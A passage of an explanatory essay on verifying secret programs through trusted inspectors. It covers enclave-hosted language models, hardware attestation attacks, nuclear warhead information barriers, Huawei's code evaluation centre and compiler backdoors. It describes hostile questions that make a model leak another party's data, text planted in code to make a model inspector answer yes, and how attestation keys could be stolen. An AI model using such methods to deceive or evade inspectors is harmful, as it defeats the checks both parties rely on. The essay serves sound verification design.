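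In one example from Shumailov and colleagues, the model acts almost exactly as an inspector. A regulator wants to know whether a business stores customers' data insecurely, and the business wants to keep its code secret. The model reads the code and may output only YES or NO. Another example addresses a gap in attestation, where a fingerprint of secret code is meaningless to a customer who doesn't know what the code does. A public model could read the code inside an enclave and check it against the customer's concerns, and the result would become part of the attestation. They call this a soft guarantee.

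The paper also reports a small test of Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model was given 1,000 random graphs of 5 to 25 nodes, each with a proposed colouring, and asked whether any two connected nodes shared a colour. It was right only 35% of the time. Of the colourings it approved, 83% were correct, but it approved only 14% of all the correct ones. If an inspector judged two honest programs separately at that rate, and its errors were independent, it would pass both about one time in fifty. Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old model, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models can do. A more lasting finding is that models wrote correct code to check a colouring more often than they checked it correctly themselves, which is another reason not to rely on a model's judgment alone.

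Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully prove the model's answers are correct, because a request in ordinary language doesn't correspond to one exact function. They add that full attestation requires a model whose weights are public, but public weights also let an attacker work out misleading inputs in advance. As of early 2025, they wrote, the enclaves on Nvidia's H100 and H200 graphics processors could not guarantee that data in the processor's memory stayed confidential or that nothing remained between sessions, so operators had to isolate the machines and switch them off and on again. As an alternative, they imagine a chip that contains only the model. The parties would X-ray it to compare it with its blueprints, put it in a cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power to clear its memory.

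### A prototype from 2026

Duddu and He built what they describe as the first working version of this idea, on an Intel processor and an H100. They gave three open models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, three tasks: answering questions about one party's private document, finding what several private lists have in common, and answering questions from a private database.

An enclave can't stop a model from revealing secrets in its answers. One party can ask a question designed to make the model repeat another party's data, and the answer leaves the enclave as normal output. The system has two defences against this. Each model is retrained to resist such questions, and a second model, Qwen3-8B, reads every answer and rewrites any that reveals something sensitive. The answering model also produces a fixed amount of text each time, so the time it takes doesn't reveal how long the real answer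 was. The chip signs separate statements about the model's weights, each party's input and each answer, so a party can confirm which model produced an answer and from which data.

The results below are for questions about a private document. The leakage figures are for hostile questions and include paraphrased secrets. Accuracy measures how closely an answer's wording matches the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

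| Model | Answers that leaked, no defences | Answers that leaked, both defences | Accuracy, no defences | Accuracy, both defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 100% | 3% | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| gemma-2-9b | 100% | 1% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59% | 2% | 0.73 | 0.71 |

Across all three tasks and every type of question, average leakage with both defences was at most 5%. Accuracy fell most in the list task, where gemma-2-9b dropped from 0.78 to 0.64. Scores on unrelated tests of knowledge and common sense fell by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points.

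The true leakage was probably higher. Duddu and He counted only secrets that an automatic detector had marked beforehand. The detector looked for names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers, not for secrets like Birch's rules for spotting fraud. The model that checked for paraphrased leaks was another copy of Qwen3-8B, so it may have missed the same leaks as the copy that was meant to prevent them.

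A model needed 2 to 3 seconds to answer a question about a document, but the safeguards took longer, with 8.6 seconds for the check and another 29.4 for a rewrite. Hardware attestation added less than 0.2% in all three tasks, after about a minute at start-up to fingerprint the weights. In earlier benchmarks that Duddu and He cite, the slowdown from the enclave itself was under 7%, while one cryptographic method needs about five minutes for each token from a model of similar size. The database task was the most demanding because the system had to read every record to hide which ones a question concerned. Its overhead rose from 233% with 10 records to 2,567% with 80.

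An inspector that can only announce yes or no needs few of these defences. If a simple filter blocks every other output, a hostile question can extract at most one bit per run, however badly the model behaves. The greater danger is a wrong verdict, for example because Birch has planted text in its code that causes the model to answer yes. The attacks Duddu and He report were designed to extract secrets, not to change the answer, so they don't show how often an inspector would wrongly answer yes.

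### How researchers broke the enclaves

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks, all requiring physical access to the machine, on the enclaves that Intel and AMD build into server processors. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses a device that costs about $50. SecurityWeek reported that no software or firmware update can fix the problem. WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. According to Intel, attackers can use either Battering RAM or WireTap against data protected by its SGX enclaves, including the keys that sign attestations.

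Those two attacks worked only on machines with an older type of memory. TEE.fail, which the Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers published in October, works on newer ones. The attacker must also control the operating system, but *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) repeats a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, and SecurityWeek reported that the equipment cost under $1,000. TEE.fail defeats the latest enclaves from both companies. It also undermines attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors, which relies on an enclave in the main processor.

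Stealing an attestation key is worse than stealing one secret, because the thief can sign a statement that the agreed inspector is running in a genuine enclave when there is no enclave. The other party would check the signature, the fingerprint and the random number and find all three correct.

The chipmakers replied that they had never promised protection against physical attacks. Intel said that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against someone with physical access and doesn't prevent that person from altering the data. It added that some newer processors have an optional integrity feature that helps against attacks like Battering RAM. In its *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirmed that the newer attack affects its recent server processors and said that its position hadn't changed. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025)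 likewise announces no plans for mitigations. AMD had given the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, about an attack of the same type as Battering RAM. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 against a physical attack on the firmware of its security processor, although AMD considered that attack out of scope too.

Fabricked, an attack from 2026, doesn't need physical access. Tom's Hardware reported that it lets a malicious host read and change the memory of AMD's enclaves and forge their attestations. The researchers say it works every time and doesn't require running code inside the victim's enclave. This attack is harder to dismiss than a physical one, because enclaves are supposed to protect against a host that controls the machine's software.

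### When a party hosts the machine

The chipmakers' position makes some sense for a customer that rents machines from a large cloud company, because the company's staff would risk their jobs by tampering with them. It makes less sense between rivals, because the person with physical access to the machine may work for the other side.

If Birch hosts the inspector and breaks the enclave, it can read all of Alder's code and forge a yes for its own cheating program. Alder would notice a padded list the next morning, but it might never learn that Birch had read its fraud rules. Alder and Birch could each host a copy of the inspector and exchange lists only if both copies return yes. Alder's own copy would then protect it from a forged verdict. But each machine would hold both programs, so either company could still steal the other's secrets by breaking the enclave on its own machine.

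The inspector is safer in a data centre that neither company controls. Intel says that during attestation, owners can identify which machines they control, and that anyone relying on a machine should understand how well its owner protects it. Stephenson and colleagues similarly suggest adding a "proof of cloud" to guard against physical access. Fabricked shows that the companies would still have to trust the data centre's operator, or at least split their secrets among several operators.

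Hosting the agents is harder. Attestation was supposed to let Birch run its agent on its own machine and still convince Alder that the agent was the program that had been inspected. But Birch would then control the enclave, and it is the one company that gains from breaking it. In the nightly exchange, a successful cheat gets 6 instead of 4. If each unit of payoff is worth $1,000, the extra $2,000 from one night would more than pay for the equipment for TEE.fail, though not the expertise. Birch could move its agent to the neutral data centre as well, but it would have to send its whole fraud database there every night.

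Alder could also ask for a zero-knowledge proof about the small module that assembles the list and rely on attestation only for the fraud model. Such a proof is equally convincing no matter who owns the machine. But Birch can still assign a low score to every account worth sharing if it has broken its own enclave.

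## How both sides could come to trust the inspector

Before Alder and Birch let an inspector read their code, each company needs reason to believe that the machine is running the program they agreed on, that this program gives correct verdicts, and that nothing but the verdict gets out.

Any one of these can fail while the other two hold. The agreed program may run exactly as written and still contain a mistake, as did the proof checker that read −010 as −8. Birch may receive a correct verdict along with a copy of Alder's fraud rules. A leak is much harder to notice than a wrong yes, so ten years without a known leak is much weaker evidence than ten years without a padded list.

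### The regress argument

A sceptic could argue that an inspector only moves the problem somewhere else:

1. Alder shouldn't rely on Birch's program until somebody has checked it.
2. Alder can't check it, because Birch won't show Alder the code, so the inspector checks it instead.
3. The inspector is also a program running on a machine, and Birch may have tampered with it.
4. Alder therefore shouldn't rely on the inspector until somebody has checked that too.
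5. Whoever checks the inspector needs tools, and steps 3 and 4 apply to those tools as well.

If this is right, the checking never ends, and Alder never has good reason to act on a yes. One participant in the online discussions about how AI systems could trust each other made much the same objection to a jointly built agent. He thought that trusting the new agent just raised the original problem again.

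The premises are plausible, but the conclusion follows only if each check is as hard as the one before. Birch's program is large and secret, and Birch can change it every week, whereas the inspector can be small, public and fixed. Alder needed help checking Birch's program because Birch was hiding the code, but the two companies can write the inspector together and each read every line. Appel and colleagues built a proof checker whose users had to trust fewer than 2,700 lines of code, which is a manageable amount to read.

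As with an acting mediator that might betray it, Alder can accept up to a 3/4 chance that the inspector secretly works for Birch and will approve a cheating program. If a betrayal would leave Alder with −100 instead of 0, the limit falls to about 3%. The inspector might also leak Alder's fraud rules. If one inspection covers 100 nights, the exchange is worth 300 more to Alder than mutual defection. If a leak would reduce Alder's payoff by 10,000, Alder can accept up to a 3% chance of one.

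This reply to the regress argument leaves a gap. Alder reads the inspector's source code, but the machine runs a translation of that code. The translator and the chip it runs on are not small, and neither company wrote the translator or designed or made the chip. Checking has to end somewhere, and in practice it is hard to end it at something both sides can examine.

### Warheads behind a red or green light

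Governments have worked on a similar problem for decades. Arms control inspectors can tally deployed strategic weapons by counting missile silos, submarines and bombers. But a treaty that covered warheads in storage or awaiting dismantlement would require inspectors to confirm that a sealed container holds a genuine warhead. The country that owns it can't let them look inside, because the warhead's design is secret.

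The usual proposal is an information barrier. The UK Government's *UK arms control verification programme* describes a barrier that processes data from a measuring device and shows visitors only the result, such as a green light for a pass or a red one for a fail. It does the same job as the inspector Alder and Birch want, but processes radiation measurements instead of code.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, set out what each side needs from such a device. The host must confirm that the device won't reveal anything secret, which specialists call certification. The visitor must confirm that it works as designed and that the lights reflect a real measurement, which they call authentication. Authentication is difficult because the host usually keeps the device before the inspection and could tamper with it. The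 visitor would like to take it home afterwards and examine it, but the host has good reason to refuse because the device has by then measured a warhead. Adding electronics to protect the secret also adds places to hide a trick, and Glaser and colleagues argue that the complexity of information barriers makes both certification and authentication harder.

The two sides also have to choose a condition. Under the attribute approach, they agree on a few properties that aren't secret, and the device checks each one. The Trilateral Initiative, which Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency ran from 1996 to 2002, took this approach. According to Glaser and colleagues, its system confirmed only that plutonium was present, that there was at least a minimum mass of it, and that its mix of isotopes was within limits. This approach lets engineers develop the equipment without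 any secret object in the room. But once the host knows the threshold, it also knows how much plutonium it can withhold and still pass. If the minimum were 2 kilograms and the warhead contained 4, the host could keep back almost half.

The alternative is to compare each warhead with a reference warhead, or template, that both sides accept as genuine. This can detect missing plutonium and distinguish one type of warhead from another, but the device then has to handle a detailed fingerprint of a secret design.

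The United Kingdom and Norway tested how such an inspection would work between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. They held a preparatory visit in December 2008 to negotiate the scope of the inspection, and in June 2009 they rehearsed dismantling a single notional warhead. Norway played the country with the weapon and Britain played the visitor. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, a report on the work from 2010 to 2015, describes six further exercises on what makes people confident in an inspection, with participants from universities in six countries. The partners also continued to develop an information barrier, to learn how to build technology that both sides can continue to trust.

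Neither side got certainty. Reistad and Elbahtimy concluded in *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* that the need for secrecy probably makes complete confidence impossible, or at best very hard to reach, so they studied how trust fills the remaining gap. The US Department of Energy (2017) drew a similar lesson from its work with Britain, where the key was to balance protecting information against providing enough of it. Alder and Birch have some advantages over these governments, because they can state their condition exactly and test copies of the inspector on dummy programs as often as they like without exposing anything.

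### Measuring without recording the secret

Glaser and colleagues proposed avoiding the problem by never recording the secret measurement. In their example, Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that both contain the same number, without revealing the number. Suppose there are 37 in each.

1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets.
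2. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles in them. In each pair, the two counts match.
3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, which happened to hold 8,214 marbles each.
4. Bob counts 8,251 marbles in both buckets and accepts that the bags were equal. He can't work out the 37, because he never knew the 8,214.

If the bags held 37 and 30 marbles, Alice could cheat by preparing one pair with 8,214 and 8,221. But this would work only if Bob left that pair for last, and the chance of that is one in ten.

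In warhead inspections, neutrons take the place of the marbles. A source fires neutrons through the warhead, and detectors on the far side count how many get through at each point. Glaser and colleagues simulated this with detectors that started from random values. Differences between two readings revealed 800 grams of missing plutonium, as well as substitutes made of lead or plutonium dioxide. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Barak, Glaser and Goldston, 2014) developed the method further. Glaser (2015) describes a version in which the host secretly loads each set of detectors with a "negative" of the reference warhead, so that the negative and the measurement add up to a uniform image.

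Suppose the reference warhead lets through 3,200 neutrons at a certain point, and the two sides have agreed on a total of 5,000. The host preloads each of two detectors with a count of 1,800. The reference warhead brings one detector to 5,000, and a genuine warhead brings the other to 5,000 as well. The visitor already expected that total, so they learn nothing about the 3,200.

Now suppose the host presents a fake that lets through 3,900. With the honest load, the total would be 5,700. The host could hide this by loading only 1,100 into the detector meant for the fake, but the visitor decides at random which detector goes with which object:

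| | Detector loaded with 1,800 | Detector loaded with 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| **As the host hoped** | Reference: 5,000 | Fake: 5,000 |
| **The other way round** | Fake: 5,700 | Reference: 4,300 |

The host escapes detection in a given round half the time. Its chance of escaping in every one of five rounds with fresh detectors is one in 32, in line with the 95% confidence that Glaser gives for five rounds.

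Neutron counts vary randomly, with a typical spread equal to the square root of the average, so a count that averages 3,200 varies by about 57. If the host always loaded exactly 1,800, the visitor could measure the spread of the totals over many rounds and calculate the 3,200 from it. The host therefore has to vary its load randomly too, by about 42, the square root of 1,800. The totals then have a spread of about 71, the square root of 5,000, whatever the warhead contains. The fake's excess of 700 is about ten times this spread, so the visitor can still detect it.

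*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* showed by calculation that the method can detect diverted material reliably while revealing nothing about a genuine item. Philippe and colleagues (2016) then demonstrated it with real detectors in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. The detectors contained droplets of superheated liquid, which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The experiment could confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. Because the detectors had no electronics, they had no software to alter or memory to search, and an inspector could count the bubbles without needing another machine to check the detector.

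The method still needs a genuine reference warhead, and it can show only that two objects match. Alder and Birch could easily test whether two files are identical, but their programs are supposed to differ. They can still adopt the underlying principle that an inspector can't leak a secret it never receives. The same principle makes it attractive for each company to send a zero-knowledge proof instead of its program.

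### The centre that read Huawei's code

Britain ran a much closer equivalent of a code inspector. The Chinese company Huawei had supplied equipment for British telephone networks since the mid-2000s, and the government worried that China might exploit flaws in it. In November 2010, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, or HCSEC, opened in Banbury. Its staff examined Huawei's source code and reported their findings to the network operators and the government.

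Huawei owned the centre, paid for all of it and employed the staff. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013) attacked this as self-policing. The committee of British parliamentarians had assumed, until it asked, that the signals intelligence agency GCHQ ran the centre. It recommended that GCHQ employ the staff. GCHQ replied that Huawei's own employees could use internal systems, such as the database of known faults, that the company almost never opened to outsiders. Access was a concern because Huawei did not start releasing all the code the centre needed until March 2012.

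The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review by the National Security Adviser, agreed with GCHQ that the centre's staff should work for Huawei. If they worked for anyone else, Huawei's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers would complicate their access to the code. But the review also recommended an oversight board with a GCHQ chair and a Huawei deputy chair, a leading role for GCHQ in senior appointments, and a yearly audit of the centre's independence.

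As a result, Huawei and the government divided the controls in a way that resembles certification and authentication. Huawei's and the government's security teams both had to approve the centre's new building as a safe place for the company's source code. Huawei paid the staff, but they needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers. Huawei and the centre decided the budget, while the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, had the final say over which products the staff examined.

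In 2018 the centre completed 39 evaluations of products from its owner, Huawei, and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) offered only "limited assurance" that the risks were manageable. The NCSC blamed the faults on poor engineering and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. The board, whose deputy chair was a Huawei executive, agreed on the report unanimously. This is good evidence that an inspector can criticise the company that pays it, at least when a government is watching closely and the company wants to keep its customers.

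The centre's record is weaker evidence that such an inspector can find a fault that someone has hidden on purpose. GCHQ had told the committee years earlier that nobody could go through more than a million lines of code and be sure they had found everything. The centre's hundreds of findings don't show how many faults it missed.

The audits had limits too. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* describes how Ernst & Young audited the centre's budgets, hiring, purchasing, planning and reporting for 2020. The auditors found that Huawei had delivered late on six of nine requests for hardware, and that the director's written authority to manage money and staff had lapsed on 21 December, though Huawei later renewed it. But the audit excluded the quality of the technical work and the security of the building and computers. It therefore supported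 the claim that the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters, but offered little evidence on whether the centre's findings were right or its secrets were safe.

The centre's most persistent problem was showing that the code it had read was the code running in the networks. Programmers write source code that people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into a binary that machines can run. The centre read source code, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had built in China. The obvious test was to rebuild the binaries from the source and compare them with the ones in use.

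When the centre tried this on four products, it found that some of Huawei's build tools produced different output from the same source, machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, and components with the same version number differed significantly. One product had a repeatable build, but no British operator could install that version. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that, until Huawei fixed its build process, nobody could be confident that the source code in Banbury matched the binaries in use. In 2020, ten years after the centre opened, Huawei supplied builds of eight products that the centre could link to their source, and it promised the same for all network products sold in Britain from that December.

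### From source code to the running program

Huawei's trouble appears to have come from disorder, but somebody could break the link between source and binary deliberately. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how in a lecture in 1984:

1. Change the compiler so that it recognises the source code of the login program and adds a secret password to the binary.
2. Change it again so that it also recognises its own source code and adds both changes to any new compiler it builds.
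3. Build this compiler and install it.
4. Delete both changes from the source code.

The source code is now clean, but the installed compiler still adds the secret password to every login program. If a suspicious user rebuilds the compiler from the clean source, they must use the installed compiler, which adds the trap to the new one. An attacker could use the same method to make an inspector announce yes whenever a program contains a certain string of characters. Alder could not find this trap by reading the inspector's source.

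David Wheeler developed diverse double-compiling to test for such traps. Suppose Alder suspects compiler A and has its source code, along with an unrelated compiler, T. Alder uses T to build a new compiler from A's source. The new binary will differ from A's because T translates code differently, but it should behave as the source specifies. Alder then uses this new compiler to build A's source again. The result should match A bit for bit if A is a faithful translation of its source, and differ if A contains a trap.

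Alder can use T without being sure it is trustworthy, as long as it doesn't contain a trap for this particular compiler. Birch would have to plant that trap without knowing which compiler Alder would choose as T. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source. The test also requires a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input, and some of Huawei's tools did not do this.

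Programmers call a build reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source and tools gets an identical binary. Ordinary builds often differ for trivial reasons, such as a compiler that stamps each binary with the time. Once developers remove such differences, Alder and Birch can each build the inspector on their own computers and compare fingerprints. If the fingerprints match, a trap would have to be in both companies' tools. Reproducible builds also matter for attestation. A chip can report the fingerprint of the program it has loaded, but this helps Alder only if Alder knows which fingerprint the agreed source code should produce.

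### Old chips and random choice

The compiled code runs on a processor, and a company can't read a modern processor as it would read 2,700 lines of code. To get around this, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a prototype information barrier for warhead inspections on the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. Its designers had no reason to sabotage an inspection decades later. The 6502 also has only about 3,500 transistors, compared with billions in a current server processor, and they are large enough for both sides to examine under a microscope.

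But a 6502 can carry out only a few hundred thousand simple instructions a second and directly address at most 64 kilobytes of memory. That is too little for a language model, but perhaps enough for a very small proof checker. The proof checks in Necula and Lee's experiments took no more than about a million instructions on a 1996 computer, so an old chip might manage something comparable in a minute or so, if it all fitted in memory. An old design also doesn't protect against someone who makes a counterfeit chip today and prints the old label on it.

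Random selection can deal with counterfeits. Suppose Birch supplies ten supposedly identical devices. Alder picks one at random for the inspection and takes the other nine apart. If Birch has doctored two or more, Alder will take apart at least one of them. If Birch has doctored only one, Alder finds it nine times out of ten. Birch gains from tampering only if success is worth more than nine times what it would lose by getting caught. With 100 devices, success would have to be worth more than 99 times the loss.

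This works well with an information barrier because the visitor can dismantle devices that have never measured anything secret. The same is true of Bob's nine pairs of buckets. The device that Alder picks will hold both companies' code, so the companies should destroy it afterwards. If Alder builds the devices, Birch should pick. If an outside firm builds them, the companies can pick together by each sealing a random number and using the sum to choose a device.

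Random selection catches only the faults that dismantling can reveal. If all ten devices have the same subtle flaw from the same factory, Alder could take apart nine of them and wrongly take their similarity as a sign that the tenth is sound.

### Building on neutral ground

In the online discussions, supporters of building a joint agent on neutral ground argued that this was quite different from inspecting each other's machines. A party that opens its own machine to a rival controls everything the rival sees and exposes itself to espionage. On neutral ground, both parties have equal and limited control, and they reveal only the methods they use to build.

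Critics replied that the two might never agree on a design, and that either could secretly build another agent at home to cheat on the deal. Both objections are serious for the kind of agent the contributors had in mind, which would act for both sides and pursue a negotiated mixture of their goals. They have less force against an inspector. Alder and Birch don't have to merge their goals to agree on a condition and a small checker. Birch could still cheat with a second program at home, but joint construction can't prevent that, so the safeguards that tie the inspected program to the nightly list must.

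Watching the construction mainly helps each company confirm that the agreed program is running. Each could bring its own compiler, see the other load the program, and help seal the case. But watching only helps someone who would recognise a trick. If Birch's engineers understand chips much better than Alder's, they could suggest a flawed component that Alder's engineers would examine and approve. Someone could also have tampered with the components before they arrived. Alder and Birch could reduce this risk by buying more parts than they need from several suppliers and choosing among them at random, so neutral ground works best combined with the other methods.

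### Lies that neither company could detect

If the inspector is a firm, or a machine that somebody at a firm controls, Akbarpour and Li's *Credible Auctions* (2020) offers a way to work out which lies it could tell without being caught. They study an auctioneer who promises to follow certain rules but speaks to each bidder privately. A deviation from the rules is safe if each bidder, taken separately, could have seen the same thing from an honest auctioneer. A mechanism is credible if the auctioneer does at least as well by following the rules as by any safe deviation.

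In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A winner who bids $100 and pays $99 can't tell whether another bidder really offered $99 or the auctioneer made it up. In a first-price auction, winners pay what they bid, so the auctioneer has nothing to exaggerate. Akbarpour and Li prove that, among sealed-bid auctions that maximise revenue and in which only winners pay, the first-price auction is the only credible one, under standard assumptions about the bidders.

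They also describe a middleman who earns a commission for passing a seller's price to a buyer, but who can quote a higher price and keep the difference. The archive sale would be open to a similar fraud if the inspector set the price halfway between the two limits and handled the money. Alder's limit is $800,000 and Birch's minimum is $420,000, so the correct price is $610,000. The inspector could charge Alder $700,000, the correct price if Birch's minimum were $600,000, and pay Birch $520,000, the correct price if Alder's limit were $620,000. Neither company would see anything odd, and the inspector would keep $180,000.

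An inspector that announces only a yes or a no has less room to lie, but it still has some. In the nightly exchange, suppose that programs must cooperate on a yes and defect on a no to pass:

| What the inspector does | What Alder sees | What Birch sees |
|---|---|---|
| Announces no to two honest programs | A no, which Birch's program could have caused | A no, which Alder's program could have caused |
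| Announces yes although Birch's program cheats | A padded list after a yes | A verdict that it knows is wrong and is happy with |
| Tells Alder yes and Birch no, when both are honest | A padded list after a yes | A full list after a no, which a program that always cooperates would send |
| Gives both programs to an outsider | Nothing unusual | Nothing unusual |

The false no and the leak to an outsider are safe in Akbarpour and Li's sense. A padded list after a yes is different because an accurate inspector would not have approved a program that sends one. But if Birch could have swapped its program after the inspection, the inspector can blame Birch, and Alder can't tell who is lying. Better safeguards against a swap therefore make it harder for the inspector to lie.

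The definition leaves out lies that one side knows about and welcomes. If the inspector sells Alder's code to Birch, Birch has seen something with no innocent explanation, but it won't complain because it benefits from the sale.

Some changes to the procedure remove the opportunity to lie. If the inspector announces its verdict in public, it can't tell the two companies different things. If it gives a separate verdict on each program, a company that has run the same checker on its own program will know when the inspector has wrongly failed it. A joint verdict hides which program failed, so a company whose own program passed can't tell whether the inspector lied or the other program failed. Alder and Birch would have to decide whether they care more about hiding which program failed or about catching a false verdict.

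Trust also depends on how the inspector is paid. A commission for each approval gives it a reason to approve dishonest programs. A fee for each inspection may give it a reason to fail honest ones, because their owners will pay to try again. A flat yearly fee avoids both problems, but an inspector paid this way may have little to lose by accepting a bribe.

### Audits, bonds and several inspectors

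Akbarpour and Li quote a trade newsletter on online advertising, where an intermediary can cheat publishers and advertisers as long as the two never compare their data. The simplest audit is for the two sides to compare what they know. If the inspector reports "no" but Alder and Birch both insist that their programs passed the checker, either one of them is lying or the report was false. To find out which, they could give both programs to an auditor. If the inspector always gives the same verdict on the same files, the auditor only has to run the agreed procedure again. The inspector doesn't have to keep copies of the programs, because it can publish a fingerprint of each one that lets the companies show they are resubmitting the same files. But the auditor is then another outsider who has had access to both companies' secrets.

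A bond is money that the inspector deposits and loses if an audit exposes a lie. If auditors check a fraction *p* of verdicts and the bond is *B*, lying for a bribe of *g* doesn't pay as long as *pB* is at least *g*. If each unit of payoff is worth $1,000, Birch would pay at most $2,000 for a false yes, which raises its payoff from 4 to 6. If auditors check one verdict in 20, a bond of $40,000 is enough.

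Leaks are much harder to deter. Suppose Birch would pay $5 million for Alder's fraud rules, and there is a 1% chance that anyone would trace the leak. The bond would then have to be $500 million. Somebody would also have to judge whether a leak had happened and who was responsible. Alder might falsely claim a leak to get the inspector punished.

The companies could also hire several inspectors. Suppose each has an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, and that a corrupt one will do whatever harm it can:

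| Arrangement | Risk of a false yes | Risk of a false no | Risk of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inspector | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Three inspectors, and all must say yes | 0.01% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Three inspectors, and the majority decides | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.3% |
| Three inspectors computing on shares of the code | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Using three inspectors and taking the majority verdict makes false verdicts rarer, but it nearly triples the risk of a leak if each inspector reads the code. In the last row, each inspector receives only a random-looking share of each program, and the three use secure computation to reach the verdict, with a protocol that can withstand one dishonest participant. Reading the code or changing the result would require two of them to conspire.

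The figures for three inspectors depend on the 5% chances being independent. Three firms in three countries might be about as independent as Alder and Birch could hope for, but if they all ran the same checker on the same model of chip, a single flaw could corrupt all three.

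## How both sides could come to see the inspector as neutral

An inspector can run exactly the program that Alder and Birch agreed on, leak nothing, and still favour Alder. Methods for catching a dishonest inspector won't detect this bias, because it can arise without anyone lying.

### Where partiality comes from

Bias is easiest to overlook in the condition the inspector checks. The earlier definition of a full list, every account scored above 0.8 in the last 30 days, applies equally to both companies. But if Alder's model gives such scores to 5,000 accounts a month and Birch's stricter model gives them to 50,000, Birch has to hand over ten times as many. The companies could instead require equal numbers of accounts, equal shares of their customers or equal spending on preparation. Each rule sounds fair, but each produces different lists. A requirement to use a restricted programming language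 also looks neutral, but it favors a company that already uses that language.

The inspector may also make more mistakes about one company's programs, perhaps because its developers tested it mainly on code like Alder's.

The firm that runs the inspector has interests too. If Alder orders 200 inspections a year and Birch orders two, the firm would lose more business if Alder left. Even without a bribe, it could settle doubtful cases in Alder's favour, for example by spending an hour trying to verify Alder's program before giving up, but only ten minutes on Birch's.

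Finally, somebody has to build and host the machine. If Alder's engineers wrote the checker, they know which proofs it handles well and where it is weak. A host can favour one side without breaking any seal, for example by scheduling maintenance when the other side usually submits its updates.

### When the errors are unequal

Suppose that, in the verdict game with the usual payoffs, the inspector never rejects an honest program but passes half of Alder's cheating programs and only one in ten of Birch's. Against an honest partner, cheating earns Alder 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5 and Birch 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5. Honesty earns each company 4, so both stay honest even though the inspector favors Alder.

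If the rate for Alder rises to 0.7, cheating earns Alder 4.5. Birch can work this out too, so it defects, and both companies end up with 1. Alder therefore has a reason to want an inspector that is strict with Alder.

The original rates of 0.5 and 0.1 still expose Birch to more risk if neither company is sure that the other is honest. Suppose a betrayal would leave its victim with −100, and each company thinks the other is cheating with probability *c*. Submitting an honest program is worth 4 − 53.5*c* to Birch and 4 − 13.1*c* to Alder, while staying out is worth 1 to either. Birch should therefore stay out if *c* is above about 5.6%, while Alder should stay out only if *c* is above about 23%.

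False rejections do a different kind of harm, because both companies lose the same exchange after a joint no, but the suspicion may fall mostly on one of them. Suppose the inspector catches every violation but wrongly rejects 20% of Birch's honest programs and 1% of Alder's. Before the inspection, Alder thinks there is a 5% chance that Birch's program violates the condition. If Alder's own program is honest and Alder knows both error rates, it should raise that estimate to about 20% after a no. If it thinks the 1% rate applies to both companies, it will raise the estimate to 73%. The inspector should therefore publish a separate error rate for each company's style of program.

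### The condition can decide who gets what

An inspector can make an unequal deal as stable as an equal one. Suppose the condition requires Alder's program to send its full list after every yes, and Birch's program to send its full list with probability *y* and padding otherwise. Both must send padding after a no. Alder then expects 4*y* and Birch expects 6 − 2*y*. A company that submits any other program causes a no and gets at most 1, so every *y* from 1/4 to 1 gives an equilibrium. At *y* = 1/2, Alder expects 2 and Birch expects 5, and an inspector that never makes a mistake will enforce this deal every night.

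This follows from the folk theorem, which doesn't determine which of these deals the two sides will reach. If Birch drafts the condition and Alder signs it without calculating the split it implies, Birch has decided that split before the inspector reads any code.

A symmetric rule is one answer. The companies could accept only conditions that stay the same when someone swaps their names, and that leave no gains unclaimed. In the original game this points to mutual cooperation, with 4 each. The rule is less decisive when the companies differ. Suppose again that Alder is much larger and gains 10 instead of 6 by padding its list when Birch sends a full one. Several principles that ignore the companies' names now give different answers:

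| Principle | How often Alder may pad | Alder expects | Birch expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains over no deal | Never | 4 | 4 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 12.5% | 4.75 | 3.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 15.8% | 4.95 | 3.37 |
| Largest total that leaves neither below 1 | 75% | 8.5 | 1 |

John Nash's solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains compared with no deal. The solution by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain without leaving the other worse off than with no deal. Alder could gain at most 7.5 and Birch at most 4.5, and under this second solution each gets about 53% of its maximum.

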